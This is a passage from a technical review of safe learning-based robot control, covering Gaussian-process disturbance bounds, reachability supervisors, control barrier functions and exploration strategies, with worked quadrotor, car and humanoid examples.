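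Two other warning signals failed in the same test. Disagreement among several copies of the prediction network stayed low throughout the zone because the copies were all wrong in the same way. The second signal, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), compares successive safety estimates. It stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, since estimates learned from the same wrong model can agree perfectly. Local confidence avoids this weakness because it uses measured residuals.

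Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, their method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other methods. Yet they describe it as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. Their theorem limits the fraction of steps in a run at which the error exceeds the radius. For a run of 100 steps with the settings of their simulated arm, the limit is 47% of steps, with 95% probability. All of those steps could fall just before a collision without contradicting the theorem.

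### Disturbances that change over time

The fan also broke an assumption of the framework, in which d(x) is a fixed function of the state. The warning-time formula allows for changes that the vehicle meets by moving. A quadrotor hovering at 0.3 m when someone switches on a fan does not have to move at all. If the disturbance at a fixed state can change by up to R per second, the same argument gives

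Δt = m / ( (L_d + L_D) C + R ).

A fan whose push reaches 2 m/s² within 0.1 s has an R of 20, which cuts the 0.05 s to 0.025 s.

Old readings can delay the alarm further. Suppose the Gaussian process holds 100 readings of zero from one height, the bound is ±2 m/s², and the air there suddenly pushes down at 3 m/s². With fixed settings, the mean is roughly the average of all readings, so it takes 200 new readings, or two seconds at 100 readings per second, to reach −2 m/s². The 2014 margin would have been negative at the first reading. Averaging makes local confidence less sensitive to noise but slower to respond when the air changes. Fisac and colleagues report quick detection in the fan flight, so old readings evidently did not dominate there. Adding time to the kernel, as they suggest, would reduce the delay if the time scale is short enough.

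Some alarms will be unnecessary. For example, *Staying on Spec* (2026) reports a maritime experiment in which the disturbances measured in two of 60 trials in waves fell outside the range that its safety computation had assumed. The paper notes that this does not necessarily take the system out of its computed reachable set, because that set already reflects worst-case behaviour.

### Retreating under the same model

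Once the check triggers, the vehicle depends on the safe controller, which comes from the same computation as the bound that has just failed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a shared model error can invalidate both the decision to let a command through and the fallback. Huriot and colleagues state that their own method has the same limit, since it decides when to switch but does not certify that the fallback policy is safe.

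The altitude flights tested this only mildly. A vehicle sinking towards the floor needs full thrust whatever the disturbance is, so the safe controller took the right action even though its model was wrong. For a car, the right correction depends on the model, as the simulated violations with a wrong friction value showed.

Even for the quadrotor, the safe controller can retreat to the wrong place. In the room with an air vent, the jet pushes down at 3 m/s² between 1.2 and 1.6 m, but the bound is ±1.5 m/s². When a vehicle drifts into the jet from above, it triggers the check, and the safe controller steers for the highest safety value. The faulty computation puts that value at 1.4 m, in the middle of the jet. Full thrust can hold the vehicle there, though a push of more than 6 m/s² would carry it down. But the confidence stays low, and the learner may not regain control until the next refit.

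One remedy is to give the backup controller its own disturbance bound. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the disturbance online but requires a backup controller that can hold the system in a small set under a larger, fixed bound. The method needs the fixed bound because it cannot update the estimate along a future retreat without measurements from states the system has not reached. The fixed bound again has to come from prior knowledge.

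Fisac and colleagues call local confidence a best-effort approach for a robot with limited computing power, meant to cover the time until the system has computed a new bound and safe set. In the flights with a relearned bound, it did this for several seconds. But a successful retreat also keeps the vehicle from measuring the region it just avoided. The next refit uses only readings from the region's border, and the local confidence inside the region returns to 95%.

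## How caution limits learning, and how safe sets expand

The designer controls how readily the supervisor retreats, and so how much the robot can learn, through the coverage probability p, the confidence threshold λ₀ and the time between refits.

### The caution settings

The coverage probability sets the width of the learned bound. Take the quadrotor that has measured zero disturbance at 1.0 m and above, with a signal scale of 3.5 m/s² and a length scale of 0.5 m. Changing only p has these effects:

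| Coverage probability p | Half-width far from data (m/s²) | Closed to hovering and descent | Height to start braking at 3 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 | nothing | 1.26 |
| 90% | 5.8 | nothing | 1.41 |
| 95% | 6.9 | below 0.40 m | 1.50 |
| 99% | 9.0 | below 0.62 m | 1.57 |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | below 0.72 m | 1.61 |

Fisac and colleagues warn that a p close to 1 can leave a small or even empty safe set, while a low p gives a large safe set whose guarantees are more likely to look unreliable once new measurements arrive. In this example, the safe set changes abruptly between 90% and 95%, although the vehicle has equally little information about the air near the floor in both cases. At 90%, the half-width levels off just below the control authority of 6 m/s², so the vehicle may hover anywhere in the room. At 95%, it levels off just above 6 m/s², and the safe set excludes the lowest 40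 cm.

The confidence threshold λ₀ determines how much evidence against the disturbance bound can accumulate before the supervisor overrides the learner. Suppose the bound is ±0.98 m/s², from a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and p = 95%, and new readings shift the mean without changing the standard deviation. With λ₀ = 94%, a shift of 0.15 m/s² triggers an override, so small modelling errors keep interrupting the learner. With λ₀ = 90%, the shift must reach 0.33 m/s². With λ₀ = 20%, the override doesn't happen until the mean reaches 1.40 m/s², far outside the bound. A designer who lowers p to give the learner more room usually has to lower λ₀ too, because the local confidence equals p right after a refit.

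Refitting too early bases the bound on too little data. In the flight where 10 seconds of data gave an overly permissive safe set, a refit at 20 seconds corrected it. Distance flown, measured in length scales, matters more than time, because a hovering vehicle adds hardly any independent readings however long it records. In the calm-flight example, sixteen independent readings instead of four would narrow the 95% range for the signal scale from 0.18–0.86 to 0.22–0.46 m/s².

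Refitting too rarely keeps the learner under an outdated bound. In the same flight, the vehicle eventually left the first, cautious safe set. Without refits, the supervisor would have blocked part of a path that was safe under the final analysis.

Refitting after every reading would disable the online check, because the local confidence would always return to p and could never fall below λ₀. The only protection would then be the recomputed safe set, which arrives with a delay.

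### How far each round of data reaches

A robot can enter unvisited regions in small steps, measuring as it goes. In the altitude example, a hovering vehicle may descend until the half-width of the bound reaches 6 m/s². With a 95% interval, this happens at a distance

r = ℓ √( −ln( 1 − (6/(1.96 σ_f))² ) )

below the lowest measurement, where ℓ is the length scale and σ_f the signal scale. For ℓ = 0.5 m, r is 0.60 m if σ_f is 3.5 m/s² and 0.16 m if σ_f is 10 m/s². The vehicle descends that far, takes new readings, and the system computes the next safe set. Opening the last metre above the floor therefore takes two rounds with the smaller signal scale and seven with the larger one.

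If the signal scale σ_f is below about 3.06 m/s², the half-width never reaches 6 m/s², and the safe set for a hovering vehicle covers the whole room from the start. For large σ_f, r is roughly 3.06 ℓ/σ_f, so doubling σ_f roughly doubles the number of rounds.

This assumes that every new reading is zero. Suppose instead that the air pushes down at 3 m/s² in the lowest half metre. With the smaller signal scale, the first round still extends the safe set down to 0.40 m, where the vehicle measures the push. Full thrust then leaves only 3 m/s² to spare, and the next step shrinks from 0.60 to 0.26 m. Reaching the floor takes three rounds instead of two, or nine instead of seven with the larger signal scale. The expansion slows in the air that needs more care, but only after the vehicle has entered that air and measured it.

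These counts are optimistic because the formula ignores velocity, noise and stopping distance. At distance r, full thrust can only cancel the worst disturbance, so the vehicle must not arrive with any downward speed. If the designer requires 1 m/s² of guaranteed braking at the lowest point, the steps in still air shrink to 0.44 and 0.13 m, and the counts rise to three and eight. Noise matters less here, since a single reading with an error of 1.4 m/s² shortens the original steps only to 0.57 and 0.14 m.

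Extending the range of descent speeds takes separate rounds. If the length scale in speed is 1 m/s, each round adds 1.2 m/s with the smaller signal scale and 0.31 m/s with the larger one. A vehicle that has never descended faster than 1 m/s needs two rounds with the smaller scale, or seven with the larger, before its data support a descent at 3 m/s. It also has to repeat the faster descents at lower altitudes, because the edge of the safe set depends on both speed and altitude.

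Each round requires computing a new safe set. Herbert and colleagues took 207 seconds on average to update the safe set for a ten-variable quadrotor model, so seven rounds would take about 24 minutes of computing.

### When the safe set stops growing

A safe set cannot expand if it starts empty. Before any data is collected, a Gaussian process with a signal scale above 3.06 m/s² allows disturbances beyond the control authority everywhere, so the safe set is empty. The supervisor then never lets the learner act, and the robot cannot collect the readings that would narrow the bound. Fisac and colleagues avoided this by starting from a constant bound of ±1.5 m/s². For a similar reason, *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead of worst-case bounds. Worst-case disturbances from several sources can together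 exceed a humanoid's control authority and leave an impractically small set of recoverable states.

Noise can also stop the expansion, depending on its cause. Independent sensor errors average out over repeated readings. With a signal scale of 10 m/s² and a sensor error of 3.5 m/s², one reading leaves a half-width of 6.5 m/s² even at the measured state, which is too wide for hovering. A second reading reduces it to 4.7 m/s², and the expansion can begin. Gusts keep pushing the vehicle even after repeated readings have pinned down their average. If a 95% bound has to cover gusts with a standard deviation above 3.06 m/s², no amount of data will make hovering certifiable.

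The safe set can also stop growing at a barrier with safe states on the far side. Suppose an air vent pushes the vehicle down at 7 m/s² between heights of 1.2 and 1.6 m. Engineers have measured this jet with a wind gauge, but the vehicle has flown only above it. If the vehicle sinks into the jet at full thrust, it leaves at 0.9 m/s. If the air below is calm, the vehicle can then stop within 7 cm, so the crossing is harmless.

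The supervisor cannot determine this beforehand. Just below the jet, the nearest readings show a push of 7 m/s². Farther down, the bound returns to its full half-width of 6.9 m/s², given a signal scale of 3.5 m/s². The worst-case push therefore exceeds the control authority all the way to the floor, and further flights above the jet will not change this. Somebody would have to measure the air below the jet by other means or place the vehicle there by hand.

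*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) limits its guarantee to control policies that can be reached from known safe ones along a continuous path of safe policies. To discover other safe policies, the robot might have to try an unsafe one.

### A learner that follows its task

The switching rule does not direct the learner to places where new measurements could expand the safe set. The task determines where the learner goes within the limits the rule sets. A quadrotor told to hover at 1.5 m will never measure the air at 0.40 m, even if the safe set already extends that far. A cost that penalises low safety values, such as the logarithmic term described earlier, pushes the learner, and therefore its measurements, away from the edge of the safe set.

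The same gap appears in the control inputs. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a controller pursuing its task records how the system responds to the commands the task needs. A car that is speeding up collects data on accelerating, but when it gets close to the car in front and has to brake, it may have no data on braking.

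### Testing the safe control early

Castañeda and colleagues make the car test its brakes while there is still plenty of room. They start from a *control barrier function* B(x), which the designer constructs in advance. Like the safety value, it is zero or more inside the safe set. At every state, some control must satisfy

Ḃ ≥ −γ(B),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. B may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all once it reaches zero.

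A Gaussian process estimates how far the real Ḃ differs from the model's prediction for each state and control. The controller then uses the lowest plausible value of Ḃ. Suppose there is only one control, for example thrust. Let w be the estimated gain in Ḃ per unit of thrust, s the standard deviation of that estimate, and β the number of standard deviations that the guarantee requires. More thrust can make the system certifiably safer if

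|w| > βs.

With w = 1, β = 3 and s = 0.2, each added unit of thrust raises the lowest plausible Ḃ by about 0.4 when thrust is already large. With s = 0.4, each added unit raises the expected Ḃ by 1 but adds up to 1.2 of uncertainty, so more thrust no longer helps. With several controls, the condition for more input to help is that the matrix β²Σ − wwᵀ has a negative eigenvalue, where Σ describes the uncertainty in each control direction. The corresponding eigenvector gives a safe direction.

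The algorithm checks this condition at every step. If the smallest eigenvalue rises nearly to zero, the algorithm briefly applies the safe control, records the response and returns to the task. In a simulated test, a car driving at 20 m/s began 100 m behind another travelling at 14 m/s. The following car aimed for 24 m/s and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. It started without any data, and the region in which it had a certified safe direction grew with each triggered measurement.

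Castañeda and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe set with a chosen probability, even in unvisited regions. The proof needs the kind of norm limit discussed earlier, a safe direction at the start, and a B that is valid for the real system. It also assumes that the control input can be as large as necessary. These assumptions remove most of the problem at the quadrotor's floor. If B is valid there, some control can always keep the vehicle from hitting the floor, so the designer must already know that the disturbance cannot overpower the control. The method then finds which control works.

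It could still help with the weak battery from the earlier example. A burst of full thrust at 2 m would reveal the missing power while the vehicle has room to recover. A gentler burst might not reveal it, because the method assumes that a control's effect is proportional to its size.

### Exploring without a backup controller

If the uncertainty is too large, no control passes the worst-case test. Most methods then switch to a backup controller that needs its own safety proof. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, instead choose the control with the highest plausible value of Ḃ. This control would be the safest if the optimistic estimate were right. If the estimate is wrong, the resulting measurement lowers it, and the algorithm tries another control.

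The guarantee depends on a race between learning and movement. The worst-case test includes a safety margin, so it fails while the system is still some distance from the edge. A known limit on the system's speed then gives the minimum time before it can get there. A norm limit gives the maximum number of measurements needed before some control passes the test again. If the system can take that many measurements in the available time, it stays safe with the chosen probability. (The published theorem has the inequality for the sampling interval the wrong way round, though the text around it correctly asks for fast sampling.)

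Capone and colleagues simulated a car and a quadrotor with no prior knowledge of how the controls affected each vehicle's motion, apart from ten data points used to choose the kernel settings. In single runs with a measurement every 10 microseconds, both vehicles stayed safe. The car stopped needing exploratory controls after about 6 seconds, and the quadrotor after about 2. In a further comparison with 100 runs per setting, the method failed less often than random exploratory controls, but it also failed at low sampling rates.

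Such fast sampling would be hard to achieve on a real robot. If the quadrotor computed its acceleration from two speed readings taken 10 microseconds apart, with errors of 0.01 m/s each, the typical error would be about 1,400 m/s². It would need a very fast and precise accelerometer instead. The simulated quadrotor was also allowed an unusually high thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, which is about 1,500 times gravity if the units are m/s². A vehicle with only 6 m/s² to spare has far less time to try out a wrong control.

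As in Castañeda and colleagues' work, the designer must supply a function that is valid for the real system, but here it must be valid with some margin. The method therefore assumes that a safe control exists at every state instead of using a backup controller.

### Planning the return before leaving

Another group of methods sends the robot towards uncertain states only if it has a plan for getting back. Cao and Coogan, in *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, assume a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe forever. At each step, their algorithm looks for a plan that reaches the goal under every disturbance within the learned bound. If there is none, it looks for a plan that collects informative measurements, preferably near the goal, and ends back in the safe region. The robot carries out only the first action and plans again. If both searches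 fail, it continues with the previous plan, which still leads back to the safe region.

In one of Cao and Coogan's simulations, a car had to cross a partly icy road and avoid obstacles. At first it could not guarantee reaching the goal, so it explored for a few steps. The new readings narrowed the bound enough for a complete plan, and the car drove to the goal. The computation took about 18 minutes per action on one processor core, while each action lasted 0.05 seconds. Cao and Coogan note that much of the computation could run in parallel, but it would need to be about 20,000 times faster for real-time use.

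The theorem guarantees safety with high probability, but it does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. The short planning horizon also limits exploration. The car planned four steps ahead, so it could explore only where it could return within 0.2 seconds.

Prajapat and colleagues do guarantee progress. Their robot also needs a plan that returns to a known safe set under every plausible model. In addition, under at least one of those models, the plan must pass through a state where the uncertainty is at least ε_d. If the robot follows the predicted path, it measures that state. If it deviates noticeably, the model must have been wrong somewhere on the way, and the deviation itself is informative. In both cases the robot collects a measurement where the uncertainty was at least ε_c, a smaller number related to ε_d by

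ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η) Σ_k (L + L_w)^k.

Here η is the largest possible noise, L bounds how quickly nearby trajectories separate in one step, and L_w bounds how quickly the uncertainty changes between states. The sum runs from k = 0 to one less than the number of planned steps, and long plans can make it very large. With L + L_w = 1.1, L_w = 0.1 and 50 steps, the sum is about 1,160, so noise of only 0.001 keeps ε_d above 0.11 even if ε_c is almost zero. The robot stops exploring once no safe plan reaches an uncertainty of ε_d, so noise can end the search with much still unknown.

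The theorem guarantees that exploration ends after a finite number of rounds and that, with a chosen probability, the robot never violates a constraint. The robot can then certify every connected policy that is safe with a margin of ε, though it may first need to make a short extra movement inside the safe set. The proof assumes a norm limit, a Lipschitz constant, and a starting set in which the robot can move between any two states.

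The number of rounds can be very large. For a squared exponential kernel, the guaranteed upper bound on this number grows roughly as (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)²ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies this expression by about 11 for a two-variable system and by about 94 for a six-variable one. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to any method, and the same halving raises it by a factor of about 9 in the six-variable case. Better algorithms might therefore need fewer rounds, but in the worst case the number must still grow at least as fast as 1/ε².

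A robot with only one task does not need to explore everything. A second algorithm, SageDynX, stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the best reward possible under any plausible model. In simulations of a racing car and a drone tracing a heart-shaped path, it accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored before performing the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds, which was possible because the software checks a limited number of models sampled from the Gaussian process instead of every plausible one.

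With the same disturbance bound, these plans would take the quadrotor to hardly any state that a reachability supervisor would forbid, because a vehicle that is guaranteed to be able to return to a set where it can stay safe is already inside the largest safe set. The planning adds an incentive to fly to the edge of that set and measure there. It would not get the vehicle past the 7 m/s² jet, because no return plan works under every plausible disturbance below the jet.

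### Exploring in simulation

Feng and colleagues let their robot enter uncertain states without a guaranteed return, which they can do because it explores in simulation. They want to learn which states a given balancing controller can recover from, bringing a humanoid back to a stable stance within 3 seconds. A second policy, the explorer, steers the simulated robot towards states where the prediction is uncertain and avoids only those where it is confident and bad. The balancing controller then takes over, and the outcome becomes training data. The rule is reversed on the real robot, where an uncertain state triggers the balancing controller.

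The explorer cannot place the robot directly in any state, because slightly wrong joint positions can make its body parts overlap and corrupt the simulation. It has to move the robot there, so disconnected regions remain a problem even when falls do no harm. On a simulated car with a fixed speed and limited steering, the method confidently identified 66% of the recoverable states, compared with 27% and 41% for two kinds of random exploration. Much of the remainder was reachable only through unrecoverable states. When the explorer could also push the car sideways, the share rose to 92%.

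On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the explorer could adjust the hip joints and push the torso with up to 50 N. After strong pushes, the monitor correctly classified 67% of recoverable states as recoverable at first, and 89% after 30 rounds, which took about six hours. In simulated walking with the longest pushes, the monitor reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9%. With a deliberately impaired walking policy and no pushes, it reduced them from 35% to 11%, but it interrupted 93% of the trials. The researchers also ran the monitor on the real robot without retraining it, but describe the results only qualitatively.

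This works well if the simulator contains the relevant physics. Feng and colleagues varied friction, body mass and motor settings, so their data cover many versions of a known kind of robot. A simulated quadrotor could crash near the floor thousands of times, but it would learn only about the aerodynamic effects that its programmers had modelled.

### Whether a small risk is worth the data

On real hardware, a designer who wants faster expansion can accept a small probability of failure. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, let the designer set a limit on this probability. Their method starts from at least one control policy known to be safe. It then tries the policy with the greatest uncertainty among those whose estimated risk is below the limit and which probably end where the system can be reset. It stops when the largest remaining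 uncertainty falls below a threshold.

The limit applies to each moment of a run, so the probability of failing at some point during the run can be higher. It also applies to each run separately, so the risk accumulates over many runs. Even if the risk were 1% for a whole flight, 500 independent flights would produce five failures on average, and the probability of at least one would exceed 99%.

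A good argument for accepting some risk is that an emergency may take the robot to the edge anyway, and the supervisor will then depend on a bound that nobody has tested. A single test can also protect many later flights. If a test descent has a 1% chance of crashing, and each of 1,000 later descents would have a 0.1% chance without its data, the test adds 0.01 expected crashes and could prevent up to one. Insisting on worst-case safety can also shrink the safe set until it has little practical use, as Feng and colleagues warn for humanoids.

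The main argument against it is that the risk at an unvisited state is usually not known. A 95% interval suggests a 5% chance that the disturbance falls outside it. But if the fitted signal scale is far too small, as it could be after a calm flight, the real chance can be as high as 87%, with half of those misses in the dangerous direction. The risk also accumulates. If the signal scale is correct and the rounds are independent, a 2.5% chance of a dangerous miss per round becomes 5% over two rounds and 16% over seven. Fisac and colleagues add that some failures can end the learning process, as well as damage equipment or injure people.

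The risk is therefore easiest to justify where a failure would do little damage and where its probability comes from something other than the learned bound. For the quadrotor, slow descents over a foam mat meet the first condition. At up to 1.7 m/s, an immediate override would stop the vehicle even if a push of 3 m/s² began half a metre above the floor. These flights would provide most of the missing altitude data at little risk, but no data at 3 m/s close to the floor. For that part of the edge, the designer would still need force measurements or a well-tested physical model before a figure such as 1% meant much.
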